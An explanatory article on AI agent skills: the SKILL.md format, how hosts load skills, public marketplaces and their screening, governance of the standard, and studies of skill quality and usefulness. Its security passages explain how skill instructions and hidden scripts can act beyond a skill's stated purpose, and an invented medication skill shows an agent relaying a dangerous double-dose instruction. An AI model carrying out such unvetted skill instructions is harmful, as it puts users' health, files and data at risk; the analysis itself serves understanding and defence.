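# Public marketplaces for AI agent skills: authorship, adoption, safety screening and governance

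## What an agent skill is and how it changes an assistant's behaviour

An agent skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with small programs and reference files, that an AI assistant loads to do a particular task. One skill might describe how a company lays out its monthly sales report, and another might list the steps for filling in a PDF form. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, invented the format. Anyone can write a skill, and public marketplaces let authors publish theirs for strangers to install. Authors had published about a million skills by October 2026, according to Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026).

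### The model, the agent and the host

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. On its own, it can draft an email but not send one. An agent is a language model with tools, such as commands that save a file or post a message. When the model writes a request for a tool, ordinary software called the host carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input. The model then continues from there and can request more tools. Claude, ChatGPT and the open-source personal assistant OpenClaw are hosts.

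Installing a skill changes the text the model works from, not the model itself, and a model's behaviour depends heavily on that text. In *Agent Skills*, an October 2026 post for the foundation that now looks after the standard, Jones describes the gap that skills fill: an agent may know how to do a task without knowing a particular team's process or what that team counts as a good result.

Agent Skills' *Specification*, the published definition of the format, requires only one file, SKILL.md. The file opens with a short header containing a name of up to 64 characters and a description of up to 1,024, which should cover what the skill does and when to use it. The instructions follow in plain text with light formatting, and the standard sets no rules for their form. Authors may add scripts, reference documents and assets such as templates. Of the 163 skills in the library that *Scientific Agent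 Skills* (2026) describes, 105 include scripts and only three consist of SKILL.md alone. That library serves research agents and requires tests for every skill with scripts, so its skills are probably more elaborate than the average skill on a marketplace.

### How a skill loads

Hosts load a skill in stages:

1. At the start of a session, the host scans its skill folders and gives the model the name and description of every installed skill, usually in the system prompt, the standing text that comes before anything the user writes.
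2. The user asks for something. The model compares the request with the descriptions and, if one fits, calls for that skill.
3. The full text of that skill's SKILL.md enters the model's working text.
4. The model follows the instructions. If they refer to another file in the folder, it opens that file; if they call for a script, it has the host run the script.

Anthropic's technical documentation, *Agent Skills*, gives the example of a PDF skill that keeps its form-filling guide in a separate file. When a user asks for a summary of a PDF, Claude reads SKILL.md, finds that the task doesn't involve a form, and doesn't open the guide.

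In most hosts, the second step depends on the model's own judgement rather than keyword matching, according to *Adding skills support*, Agent Skills' guide for people who build hosts. (Users can usually also call a skill by name.) The model therefore relies on the skill's description when deciding whether to use the skill, and people read the same description when deciding whether to install it. The skill's author writes the description, and *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that no mechanism checks that the skill's instructions stay within it.

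Loading skills in stages saves space in the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. This is measured in tokens, fragments of roughly four characters. Anthropic puts a skill's name and description at about 100 tokens and recommends a maximum of 5,000 for its instructions. With twenty skills installed, loading only the names and descriptions takes around 2,000 tokens, whereas loading all twenty skills in full could take up to 100,000, nearly all of it useless for any one request. *Building an internal agent*, by an engineer at Imprint who began as a sceptic, gives much the same reason and adds that leaving out skills the task doesn't need also leaves out instructions that might conflict.

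Once loaded, a skill tends to stay in the assistant's context. When a conversation outgrows the context window, hosts cut or summarise older messages. Agent Skills advises host makers to exempt skill text from this, because an assistant that loses its instructions partway through carries on without any visible error. A skill loaded for one question can therefore keep shaping answers for the rest of the session.

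### Text the model follows and code it runs

A skill can act through its text, which the model interprets and applies to the case at hand, and through scripts, which the host runs like any other program. These two mechanisms fail in different ways.

Skills can include scripts because models are poorly suited to some tasks. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* gives the example of sorting a list. A model can do this by writing the list out again in order, but running a sorting program takes far less computation and gives the same result every time. If a skill has no scripts, the agent has to write any code it needs on the spot, and *Scientific Agent Skills* observes that the output is then only as reliable as that code. However, only a script's output needs to enter the model's context, not its source code. Li and colleagues note that the agent therefore gets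 a result without seeing what produced it, so a harmful script can act unobserved.

Anybody can read a SKILL.md from top to bottom, but its effects are hard to predict because they depend on the model, the request and whatever else is in the conversation. Li and colleagues concede that inspection cannot show every behaviour the text will cause across all the requests users might make.

A skill with no code can still cause harm, because the model acts through the host's tools, which it can already call. *Skills & Tools*, a third-party guide to OpenClaw, lists built-in tools for running commands, editing files, sending messages and scheduling jobs. One sentence in a SKILL.md, such as an instruction to delete the draft after sending the final version, can lead the model to use two of them. The model can also write and run its own program, so code may run even if the skill's scripts folder is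 empty.

Li and colleagues state this formally. Let *A* be the set of all actions the agent can take, such as file operations, network calls and launching programs. Let *D* be the subset that a given skill declares through its description and the optional fields in its header. The standard doesn't require *D* to be complete, nor does it require the host to restrict the skill to it. Every installed skill can therefore take actions in *A* that are outside *D*, unless the host itself blocks them.

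*A* differs from host to host, so the same text can do a great deal on one host and almost nothing on another. Anthropic documents such differences among its own products. A skill that developers use through the Claude API, the company's service for building Claude into other software, runs in a closed container with no network access. On claude.ai, a skill may have full, partial or no network access, depending on the settings. In Claude Code, the company's programming agent, a skill has the same network access as any other program on the user's computer. A general claim that skills are safe or dangerous is therefore hard to interpret unless it names a host.

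### An invented example: the medication schedule

Suppose a woman who looks after her mother has worked out a good routine for keeping track of tablets. She has no training in medicine or software. She writes the routine down as a skill and publishes it. (The skill and the people here are invented.) Its SKILL.md reads:

```markdown
---
name: medication-schedule
description: Keeps a daily medication schedule and sends reminders.
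  Use when the user mentions tablets, doses or a missed dose.
---

1. Keep a list of each medicine, its dose and its times in medications.md.
2. At each time, send the user a reminder with the medicine and dose.
3. If the user does not confirm within an hour, message the family contact.
4. If the user missed a dose, add it to the next one.
```

A man with OpenClaw on his home computer installs it. That evening he mentions in a chat that he takes a blood-pressure tablet at eight every morning. The model matches "tablet" with the description and loads the file. It follows line 1 by creating medications.md with the file tool, and line 2 by setting up a daily job with the scheduling tool. The job then sends a message to his phone each morning. The skill contains no code, and every tool it uses came with OpenClaw.

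Then he misses a morning. The next day the assistant applies line 4 and reminds him to take two tablets. With many medicines a double dose is dangerous. The carer meant no harm. Perhaps her mother took only a vitamin supplement, so doubling up never mattered. Nothing malfunctioned either, since the host loaded the right skill and the model followed it. A capable model might recognise the instruction as unsafe and refuse to pass it on. But this is a weak safeguard, because skill text enters the context with the same authority as the host's own instructions and isn't marked as untrusted, and Li and colleagues report that models vary in how they respond to harmful instructions in a skill.

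The skill would also fail on the wrong host. The Claude API runs skills in a container without network access, so the assistant could keep the list but could not contact a messaging service, and a user who trusted the skill would not receive any reminders.

If the advice in line 4 is bad, it reaches every household that installs the skill, rather than the one family a carer would advise in person, and each assistant can apply it whenever somebody misses a dose. Correcting the published version may not help much. Gao, Baltes and colleagues (2026), in *From Registry to Repository*, matched 3,709 skills in software projects with originals on skills.sh, a public marketplace. About 70% of the copies were nearly word for word. Developers never modified 53% of the reused skills after adopting them, and the copies rarely took in later changes to the original. Home users may behave differently from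 these programmers, and OpenClaw has a single command that updates everything installed from ClawHub, its own marketplace. But stale guidance is still a worry for home users because it is "executed rather than read", as Gao and colleagues put it. An agent acts on what it loads, whereas somebody reading an out-of-date manual can notice the mistake and work around it.

### Custom chatbots, plugins and tool connections

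Skills can be confused with custom chatbots, plugins and the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A custom chatbot, such as the "GPTs" that OpenAI's *Using skills* (2026) compares with skills, is a separate version of the assistant built for one purpose, whereas a skill is added to the assistant a person already uses and loads only when a task needs it. A plugin is usually a package that can hold skills along with other parts, such as service connections, but products use the term differently. *@skills* (2026) reports that Claude Code places skills inside plugins, while OpenAI's Codex application lists the two side by side. MCP is a standard way to connect an agent to outside services. For example, it might give the agent access to a calendar through a set of defined operations, and a skill would then supply instructions for using that calendar well.

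### Where skills came from

Skills grew out of Claude Code. Anthropic recalls that the agent handled general work well but often lacked the procedural knowledge that real business tasks need. The company launched skills in October 2025, and within weeks developers had put thousands of them on the code-sharing site GitHub and written loaders so that rival agents could use them. Anthropic published the format as an open standard on 18 December 2025. Two days later, Willison (2025) noted in a blog post that OpenAI's documentation for Codex now covered skills.

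Skills appealed to people partly because an author only needs to be able to write instructions. Li and colleagues treat skills as the third major attempt to extend what assistants can do. The first was OpenAI's original ChatGPT plugins of 2023 and 2024. These ran on their authors' servers, and each author had to write a formal technical description of an online service and submit the plugin for review before publication. The second, MCP, followed in November 2024 and still required somebody to build a server.

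OpenClaw, earlier named "Clawd" and then "Moltbot", brought the format to a personal assistant. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, started it as a weekend project in November 2025. According to Steinberger on the OpenClaw blog, by the end of January 2026 the project had more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, a rough measure of developers' interest, and had drawn two million visitors in a single week. The program runs on a machine the user controls and takes requests through WhatsApp, Telegram and other chat apps, so its skills may be able to reach the user's own files and messages. *Skills*, in the project's documentation, directs users to ClawHub for skills that other people have written and warns them to treat those skills as "untrusted code".

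## How public skill marketplaces are organised

Public skill marketplaces differ mostly in who stores the files. A hosted registry, such as ClawHub, stores the skills that authors upload. An index, such as skills.sh or SkillsMP, lists skills that stay in their authors' own repositories (project folders) on GitHub. In a vendor directory, the company that makes the host selects which skills appear. Anthropic and OpenAI each run one.

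### ClawHub, a hosted registry

To publish on ClawHub, the carer needs a GitHub account that meets a minimum age, which was one week in May 2026. ClawHub described this requirement as a way to slow abuse without blocking legitimate contributors. She signs in and uploads her folder with one command. According to OpenClaw's *Publishing*, ClawHub then confirms that she may publish under her chosen name, validates the skill's metadata, version and files, stores the release and starts automated security checks. If validation fails, the release isn't published. If it passes, the release may stay off the normal install and download pages until the review finishes.

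The skill's listing shows its owner, summary, files, version history, downloads, installs, stars and scan results. OpenClaw's *How ClawHub Works* describes each version as a permanent record. If the carer corrects the line about missed doses, ClawHub publishes the correction as version 1.0.1 and leaves 1.0.0 unchanged.

Because ClawHub holds the files, its moderators can act on the skill itself. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* lists their options, including hiding or removing a listing and banning the account behind it. Signed-in users can report a skill for reasons such as malice, impersonation or misleading metadata. Flaws in a skill's code are a matter for its author, since ClawHub doesn't maintain other people's work. A user who spotted the double-dose instruction would find no obvious category for it, because the carer is not malicious and her description of the skill is accurate.

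The operator also decides how much outsiders can see. Xiong and Zhang (2026) lost two sources while studying ClawHub through the first half of 2026 for *After the Party*. A public repository of the registry's published files became inaccessible between March and June, and ClawHub stopped supplying the text of users' comments.

A US nonprofit, the OpenClaw Foundation, now supports the project. OpenClaw says its largest donor is the University of Michigan and that OpenAI, where Steinberger now works, is also a donor. Tencent supplies full-time maintainers for security, stability and ClawHub, while Vercel, Cloudflare, Convex and GitHub provide infrastructure. OpenAI also runs its own marketplace, a vendor directory, and Vercel runs another, skills.sh.

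### skills.sh and SkillsMP, two indexes

When a marketplace is an index, authors put their skill folders in public GitHub repositories instead of uploading them to the marketplace. One such index, skills.sh, lists all public skills that ship through its command-line installer and ranks them by number of installs. A skill can therefore be listed without its author asking.

A skill's files stay in its author's repository, which limits what Vercel can do about them. skills.sh's *Frequently Asked Questions* directs anyone who has a problem with a skill to that repository. skills.sh's *Contact* gives Vercel's security-reporting address for skills that look malicious and explains how authors can have their own listings corrected or hidden. Vercel also excludes skills that fail all of its partners' security audits, so a skill that passes only one can stay.

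Removing a listing from an index leaves the repository untouched, and people can still install the skill from there. In April 2026, GitHub (2026) described commands in its command-line tool that install skills directly from repositories. The tool writes the source and version into the header of the installed SKILL.md, so the record stays with the file when someone copies it elsewhere. Users can also pin a skill to one version so that the tool skips it during updates, which protects them from bad changes but also means they miss corrections.

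SkillsMP collects more skills but does less to check them. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, its software searches GitHub every day for repositories that contain a SKILL.md with a proper header and carry one of two topic tags. SkillsMP also says there that nobody on its team has tested all these skills and that it doesn't scan for malware "(yet)". *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) likewise lists no scanner for SkillsMP.

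It is unclear who pays for SkillsMP. In late 2025 SkillsMP's *Claude Skills Marketplace* called it an independent community project. Its site has since carried a banner inviting visitors to run any skill in Manus, a commercial agent, but the banner alone doesn't show that Manus pays for it. A competing index, agentskill.sh, makes money from advertising by selling a sponsored place on its homepage.

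### The vendor directories

Anthropic opened its directory in December 2025 with skills from ten established partners, including Atlassian, Figma and Stripe. The company told VentureBeat at the time that it shared no revenue with them and was still developing formal criteria for newcomers. By late 2026, anyone on a paid Claude plan could submit a skill to the directory, but only as part of a plugin.

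The carer would wrap her skill in a plugin, put it on GitHub and connect her GitHub account to show that she can change that repository. On the form, she would state whether the plugin reads or stores personal data, which surely includes a list of somebody's medicines. Anthropic then checks the newest version against the directory's rules and runs a security scan. The version may pass, fail or go to a human reviewer. By default, a version that passes goes live only after the carer requests publication and a reviewer at Anthropic publishes it. For a given plugin, Anthropic can let later versions go live automatically once they pass.

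The carer's files stay on GitHub, but this arrangement gives Anthropic more control than an index has. The directory keeps serving the last published version until a new one passes the checks, so edits to the repository don't reach directory users straight away. If the carer delists the plugin, people who installed it stop getting updates and may lose their copy.

OpenAI stores the plugin package itself. According to OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*, an author verifies a personal or business identity, then uploads the plugin as a ZIP file. Automated scans of any skills in the plugin must finish successfully before the author can submit it to OpenAI's review team. Once the team approves it, the author chooses when to publish. Any change to a skill requires a new ZIP, which goes through its own checks and review.

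OpenAI's submission process has a gap that affects skills like the carer's. Developers whose plugins connect to outside services must supply a video demonstration and eight test cases, five in which the plugin should work and three in which it should decline to act. OpenAI tells developers to leave this material out if their plugins contain only skills. A test case about a missed dose would expose the carer's mistake, but her submission would not include one. A reviewer might still notice the mistaken line by reading it.

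| Marketplace | Who may publish | Where the files live | Who can remove a skill | How the operator is funded | Checks before listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub (hosted registry) | Anyone whose GitHub account is old enough | On ClawHub | ClawHub's moderators | Donations to a nonprofit; staff and infrastructure from companies | Validation; automated security checks, which may hold back a release |
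| skills.sh (index) | Anyone with a public GitHub repository | In the author's repository | Vercel can remove the listing; the author or GitHub can remove the files | By Vercel, a cloud company | No approval step; skills that fail every partner audit are excluded |
| SkillsMP (index) | Anyone with a suitably tagged public GitHub repository | In the author's repository | SkillsMP can remove the listing; the author or GitHub can remove the files | Not stated | Format and tags only; no malware scan |
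| Anthropic's directory | Anyone on a paid Claude plan, subject to role | In the author's repository, with Anthropic choosing the version served | Anthropic; the author can request delisting | By Anthropic | Automated checks; by default a reviewer publishes each version |
| OpenAI's directory | Authors with a verified identity and permission from their organisation | In a package uploaded to OpenAI | OpenAI | By OpenAI | Automated checks, then a review team's approval |

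The categories describe how a marketplace works, not how safe it is. ClawHub and OpenAI's directory both store what authors send them, but ClawHub is open to almost anyone, while OpenAI must approve each package. An author can also use several routes at once, so a skill that OpenAI rejects can still be published in a public repository, where SkillsMP's software may find it the next day.

### The GPT Store

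OpenAI had already opened a marketplace for ordinary users, the GPT Store, in January 2024. It offered custom chatbots, or "GPTs", which authors could make, as with skills, by writing instructions in plain language. OpenAI announced that people had made more than three million GPTs in the two months since it introduced the feature. It also said it would pay builders in the United States according to how much people used their GPTs.

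A GPT ran only inside ChatGPT, on OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI could withdraw it from every user at once. Skills are harder to recall because they are files that people copy to their own machines and can move between hosts, and no marketplace can track all the copies.

OpenAI's documentation still covered custom GPTs in 2026, but the company now has a plugin directory for outside developers that serves both ChatGPT and its programming agent, Codex. Each plugin contains skills, service connections or both.

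### Counting skills and installs

Published totals run from tens of thousands of skills to more than four million. Most of the disagreement comes from counting different things.

Anthropic reported a million published skills and nearly 280 million installs, but did not explain which marketplaces it had counted or how it had treated copies. Cornelißen (2026), in *Agent Skills wechseln zur Linux Foundation*, cautions that these are a vendor's numbers and that outsiders can't check them.

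Yang and colleagues report that SkillsMP indexes more than four million skill files, but a skill that programmers have copied into forty repositories may well appear forty times. A file count can also include skills that a team wrote for its own project and never meant to share. *skills 2m*, a dataset on the Hugging Face platform, has 2.12 million SKILL.md entries from GitHub dating up to early July 2026, some of them in repositories with no stars. Copying on the scale that Gao and colleagues observed could account for much of the gap between the file counts and Anthropic's million, but neither SkillsMP's total nor Anthropic's comes with enough detail to show whether it does.

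Entry rules also affect how many skills a marketplace lists. In late 2025 SkillsMP included only repositories with at least two stars. Its later instructions to authors mention a file, a header and a tag, but no star minimum. If SkillsMP dropped the minimum, some of its growth since then comes from the rule change rather than from newly written skills.

Yang and colleagues collected 85,130 skills in their own crawl of ClawHub. This is the smallest of the totals, about 2% of SkillsMP's, but the easiest to interpret, because each entry is a skill that an author uploaded to one marketplace. A count of listings like this is the right one for estimating how much work a marketplace's reviewers face. The file counts are better evidence of how far the format has spread.

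Installs are even harder to interpret, and 280 million installs does not mean 280 million people. On skills.sh, the installer reports the skill, the host and a rough time. The site filters out repeats within the hour, according to its *Privacy* page, so someone who reinstalls a skill the next day is probably counted twice. Other installs are never counted. According to one page on the site, the counts come from users who opt in, but another page gives instructions for opting out. Opt-in and opt-out counting would miss very different numbers of people. Xiong and Zhang left ClawHub's install counter out of their analysis because it undercounts.

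They used downloads instead, as a measure of attention rather than active use. By 22 June 2026, ClawHub's listings had been downloaded 62.3 million times in total. The median listing had 515 downloads, and the most-downloaded tenth accounted for 47% of the total. An average such as Anthropic's, which works out at about 280 installs per skill, is therefore a poor guide to a typical skill.

### ClawHub's boom and slowdown

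ClawHub grew from 33,399 to 65,175 listings in the 91 days to 22 June 2026, a rise of 95%. Only part of Xiong and Zhang's March crawl survived, so they reconstructed the starting figure from archived records and the creation dates of listings still visible in June. Their growth estimate varied only from 94.8% to 95.1% across four definitions of a single skill.

Most of that growth came early. Of the listings visible in June, authors created 26,229 in March and 14,994 in April. By May, the last full month in the data, new listings fell to a fraction of the March peak. Work on OpenClaw itself peaked later, at 16,832 commits (saved changes to the code) in May, and fell to 7,124 in June.

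A second full crawl, on 14 July, found 68,096 listings. Of these, 63,574 had also been listed in June, and about 4,500 had appeared in the 22 days between the crawls. That is roughly 205 new listings a day, compared with 846 a day in March. Another 1,601 listings from June were gone, and the crawls can't show whether their authors withdrew them or moderators took them down.

The rate of new listings fell by about three-quarters, but the registry kept growing. Yang and colleagues' later total is a quarter larger than July's, assuming the two crawls counted in the same way. Old listings remain after the excitement fades, which adds to the work of anyone who has to check the skills. Xiong and Zhang point out that if the review budget stays fixed while the registry grows, reviewers can inspect a smaller share of listings at the same depth.

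### Who governs the format

All these marketplaces distribute skills as the same kind of folder, defined by the Agent Skills standard. Anthropic owned the standard until 22 October 2026, when it gave it, along with the name, logo, GitHub organisation and web domain, to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body under the Linux Foundation that Anthropic, Block and OpenAI had set up in December 2025. Agentic AI Foundation (2026) lists Agent Skills among four new projects that brought its total to ten, and the foundation's chief technology officer, Manik Surtani, describes the aim as shared infrastructure "with no single company controlling the outcome".

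Engineers from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other companies will maintain the standard as individuals, not as representatives of their employers. The two lead maintainers are David Soria Parra, who works at Anthropic, and Mahesh Murag, who was a product manager there when the company published the standard. Anthropic's people therefore keep a good deal of influence for now, although the company has given up ownership.

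Neither Anthropic nor the foundation named a steering committee for Agent Skills when they announced the transfer. Agent Plugins, a separate standard from August 2026 that packages skills and service connections together, does have one. Cornelißen reports that Amazon, Cursor, Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel drew up the standard without Anthropic, and that people from those five companies sit on its committee. Agent Plugins relies on the SKILL.md format for its skills, so changes the foundation's maintainers make to that format will carry over into plugins, including those in OpenAI's directory.

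Anthropic has proposed that the maintainers start with versioned releases, a formal process for proposing changes, and security guidance for people who write and install skills. The specification has no version number yet, so a host can't declare which edition it follows. Cornelißen notes that the announcement gave no timetable for any of these proposals.

The foundation controls the format but not the marketplaces. It owns none of those described here and can't take down a listing, suspend an author or order a scan. Developers can use the standard without joining the foundation. The specification covers how a skill's folder is laid out, not whether its instructions are honest or sound, so a skill that steals passwords can comply with it, as the carer's medication schedule does.

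The foundation could still have some indirect influence. GitHub's publishing command already checks skills against the specification, so if the specification required a new field, such as a list of the tools a skill is meant to use, checks like that one could make authors fill it in. The foundation might also gain some leverage by setting conditions for using the name and logo. Anthropic's proposed roadmap includes neither step. It does include security guidance, but each marketplace could choose whether to follow it.

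## Who writes skills and how good the skills are

A listing shows which account published a skill but usually not the author's profession or training, so the account could belong to a nurse, a student or a marketing department. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), whose *Skill-Composer* chooses skills from several marketplaces at once, list among their unsolved problems that marketplace records don't show who published a skill or whether anybody maintains it. Nobody seems to have published a survey of skill authors or interviews with them. The direct evidence is counts of accounts, and anything else about the authors has to be inferred from what they publish.

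### Authors

*Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), a security study, covers 6,309 listings on SkillsMP and ClawHub from 2,392 publishers, an average of fewer than three each. *From Anatomy to Smells* (Hong, Imani and Ahmed, 2026) starts from a public copy of the skills.sh catalogue with 133,149 skills from 8,808 publishers, or about fifteen each. Neither average describes a typical author, because a few accounts publish in bulk. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a collection of 138,133 distinct SKILL.md files from public repositories. Just under half of the repositories held a single skill, while the largest held 17,284, about an eighth of the collection. The typical author has therefore probably published one or two skills, but a skill picked at random has a fair chance of coming from a bulk publisher.

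Most skills are about software, and most marketplaces require a GitHub account, which suggests that most authors write software. But a programmer without medical training can publish a skill about diabetes, and a bookkeeper without training in software security can publish a script that a model wrote for her. The available data can't show how common either case is.

### What skills are for

*Agent Skills: A Data-Driven Analysis* (Ling, Zhong and Huang, 2026) covers 40,285 listings collected from skills.sh in early February 2026, which a language model sorted by name and description. Software engineering accounted for 54.7%. The largest group within it, at 24% of all listings, was infrastructure, which includes setting up and deploying software. Gao and colleagues found a higher software share, about 71%, among skills.sh skills with at least 20 installs, but they sorted skills by a professional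 outline of software engineering that also includes areas such as management. In both studies, a large minority of skills covered something else, such as writing, speech synthesis or office work.

Users install some kinds of skill heavily even though authors publish few of them. Web search skills made up only 1.4% of Ling and colleagues' listings but averaged 1,268 installs each, compared with 114 for infrastructure skills. Install counts are a rough measure, but the gap is large. Ling and colleagues suggest that search skills take a lot of work to publish because somebody has to keep them working as outside services change, whereas a skill that wraps a coding routine is easy to write and so has many close substitutes.

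Publication came in bursts. The skills.sh catalogue grew from 2,179 listings on 16 January 2026 to 40,285 on 5 February, and 8,857 of those arrived on a single day, 25 January. OpenClaw gained a record 25,432 GitHub stars the next day, so the same wave of attention probably drove both. (The dates record when a skill first appeared on skills.sh, which may be some time after its author wrote it.)

Of the listings, 46.3% shared a name with at least one other. Ling and colleagues treat these as duplicates, which somewhat overstates the duplication, since two teams could each write a code-review skill and give it the obvious name. Still, a few names appeared more than a hundred times, which looks like automated reposting. *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (2026) explains that people mostly reuse skills by copying and altering a SKILL.md file, and that marketplaces don't track where the text came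 from. The account on a listing may therefore belong to somebody who wrote very little of the skill.

### Skill smells

Hong and colleagues examined what skill authors put in their SKILL.md files and how closely they follow published advice. From the skills.sh catalogue, they selected English-language skills with at least ten downloads a week, in repositories with at least 8,000 stars. They then drew one skill from each repository, for a total of 238 files. These repositories are among the most popular on GitHub, so the average marketplace skill may well be worse.

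Two of the researchers separately labelled the sections of 128 files, compared their labels and settled the differences by discussion. They then applied the agreed scheme to the other 110 files. The scheme has 13 broad components, which divide into 44 narrower ones. The most common broad component, in 74% of files, is the task itself, often as a series of steps. An introduction appears in 64% and covers things like prerequisites and when to use the skill. References to other files, commands or background knowledge appear in 57%. Only 21% have anything on evaluating the work, such as a review checklist or tests to run.

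To set a standard for judging the files, Hong and colleagues went through the top 50 Google results for best practices on writing skills. They kept 29 sources, grouped the recommendations and settled conflicts by majority, which produced 26 pieces of advice. A "skill smell" is a breach of one of these, by analogy with "code smell", programmers' term for a feature of code that often signals trouble without being a bug. The advice comes from sources such as vendors' documentation and blog posts rather than peer-reviewed research. The researchers found no agreed advice for six of the 13 components, including evaluation.

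Simple scripts can detect five of the smells, such as a file of more than 5,000 words. For the other 21, the researchers gave a language model a definition of each smell, one example file that has it and one that doesn't. They tested the model on 53 files they had labelled by hand. About 79% of the smells it reported were real, and it found about 78% of those present.

Only one of the 238 files had no smells, and the average file had 10.5. These were among the most common:

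| Smell | What it means | Share of the 238 files |
|---|---|---|
| Rationalization loophole | Nothing discourages the agent from skipping required steps | 94% |
| Buried gotchas | Important warnings don't stand out | 81% |
| Execute without a plan | The agent starts complex work without a planning or checking stage | 78% |
| Never asks human | The agent has no point at which to ask for feedback | 77% |
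| No validation step | The agent produces its output without checking it | 69% |
| No guardrails | Nothing stops the agent from attempting an unsuitable or impossible task | 67% |

A skill with the average 10.5 smells may still be adequate, because many smells are things the author left out, and a short skill for a simple job may not need them. A skill that tidies up dates in a spreadsheet, for example, can do without progress tracking. The percentages for individual smells are also rough. When the researchers labelled files by hand, they found buried warnings in 57% of them, compared with the detector's 81% for the full sample. Hong and colleagues did not test whether any of these smells makes an agent perform worse, but they argue that it probably does, based on research on how models respond to instructions in general.

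Skill authors seldom clean up their files. Among the 142 files revised at least once, none of the smells became less common over 35 weeks. Gao and colleagues saw a similar pattern in skills that developers had written for their own projects. Additions outnumbered removals by about six to one, and only 7% of the revised skills had changes to their failure-handling instructions.

Zhang and colleagues ran a cruder check on their much larger collection, with 31 automatic tests, and found at least one defect in 91.8% of files. The most common was a description that doesn't say when to use the skill (52.3%), which matters because the model chooses skills by their descriptions. The next most common was repeating the skill's name as a heading (44.3%), which wastes a few tokens. Skill authors usually follow the official specification's mandatory rules but are less careful about its recommendations.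 Gao and colleagues found that at least 96% of skills.sh skills met each mandatory rule they checked. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.3% of files violate the specification, but their figure is so high mostly because they count departures from recommendations as violations.

The carer's medication schedule would do fairly well on checks like these because it has numbered steps, a clear name and a description that covers when to use it. It would probably lose marks for having no caveats. But none of the 26 smells covers incorrect instructions, so a detector of this kind could fail to flag the line about doubling a missed dose.

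### Model-written and mass-published skills

At least 14.4% of the files in Zhang and colleagues' collection carry an explicit sign that a model generated them. The share that models generated is higher, because many generated files have no such mark. Marked files averaged 3.23 defects and the rest 2.34. The gap was wider for safety defects, such as a password left in the text or a command that deletes files without asking. At least one safety defect appeared in 18.9% of marked files, compared with 8.2% of the others. Zhang and colleagues warn against concluding that models write worse skills than people. Careless authors may be more likely to leave the mark in, and the comparison doesn't adjust for length, even though longer skills had more defects.

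Many skills have both a human and a machine author. *Scientific Agent Skills* reports that a language model usually writes the first draft, and the library's maintainers then review the text and try the workflow if they have the software to run it. This is probably more checking than most skills get, but the maintainers say it is not validation by experts in the field, so the science may still be wrong.

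At the other extreme, some repositories hold thousands of skills, including one with 17,284. The format launched at most ten or eleven months before Zhang and colleagues' study, so that repository grew by at least fifty distinct files a day on average. Somebody must have used software to generate or gather them. They may have been gathered, since Gao and colleagues found that the repositories with the most skills were mainly libraries and marketplaces, including an archive of 8,187. Either way, the account's owner can't have read many of the skills.

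Zhang and colleagues suspect that many ordinary skills begin when a developer solves a problem with an agent, then asks it to save what it did as a skill. This would explain why so many files contain installation notes, model names, or paths to folders on somebody's own computer. If they are right, many skills record what worked once for one person. They offer this explanation only as a hypothesis, since a file doesn't show how its author wrote it.

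Fluent, well-organised text is poor evidence that a skill's author knows the subject. A model can write such text, and the person who publishes it may not know enough to correct it.

### Whether skills help

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the main test of whether skills help. It has 87 tasks in eight fields, chosen from 400 submissions. In each task, the agent gets files and an instruction in a closed environment, and a program checks whether the result is right. The agent attempts the task three times without skills and three times with skills that the task's contributor has selected. Those skills must teach a way of handling a class of problems without giving away the answer. The instruction doesn't mention them, so the agent has to find them itself.

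Across 18 pairings of a model with a host, selected skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, a gain of 16.6 percentage points. All 18 pairings improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 points. Because a pairing that starts high has less room to improve, Li, Liu and colleagues also report a normalised gain:

*g* = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / (1 − *p*₀)

Here *p*₀ is the success rate without skills and *p*₁ the rate with them. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in Codex went from 46.8% to 66.5%, so *g*, the share of failures that skills removed, is 0.197 / 0.532, or 37%. The average across all pairings was 25.5%.

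An earlier version of the benchmark gave almost the same headline gain but a different result for skills that models wrote themselves. The earlier figures come from *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills:

| | Earlier version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 86 | 87 |
| Success without skills | 24.3% | 33.9% |
| Success with selected skills | 40.6% | 50.5% |
| Gain from selected skills | 16.2 points | 16.6 points |
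| Effect of model-written skills | −1.3 points on average | −8.1, −11.3 and −11.5 points on three pairings |
| Tasks on which selected skills did harm | 16 of 84 | 13 of 87 |

Model-written skills made little difference in the earlier version of the benchmark, but in the current one they clearly made results worse on the only three pairings that Li, Liu and colleagues tested. The two columns aren't strictly comparable, because both the models and the tasks differ. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026), which also uses the benchmark, counts 79 tasks shared by the current set and an earlier set of 86, and notes that some of the shared tasks had changed.

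Li, Liu and colleagues give three reasons for the losses. Sometimes the agent never found the skill it had written, sometimes writing it took effort away from the task, and sometimes the skill contained errors stated as fact. Only the third reason concerns the quality of the text. An article republished by O'Reilly reports an engineer's further objection that asking a fresh agent to write a skill and use it immediately is much like asking it to think harder before it starts. He reported much better results with skills drawn from real debugging sessions, which contain information the model couldn't have worked out beforehand.

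The objection is fair, and published advice on writing skills takes it into account. *Authoring Agent Skills* (2026) recommends running the model without a skill first, recording where it fails, and writing only enough to fix those failures. A second copy of the model, given only the skill, then tests it. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026), a survey of 124 papers, likewise finds that checking skills before admitting them to a library and repairing them afterwards repeatedly matter. The SkillsBench result therefore applies to skills that a model writes without feedback, not to drafts that somebody has tested and corrected.

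Selected skills helped most in natural science (28.8 points) and least in mathematics (9.7) and software engineering (11.6). Li, Liu and colleagues think the gain in software engineering was small because models already know a lot about programming. If so, skill authors are publishing most in one of the fields where skills add least. Standard-length skills added 21.5 points, while the most comprehensive ones added only 0.7. When skills did harm, they typically prescribed an unnecessarily heavy procedure or replaced an approach the model would have handled better by itself.

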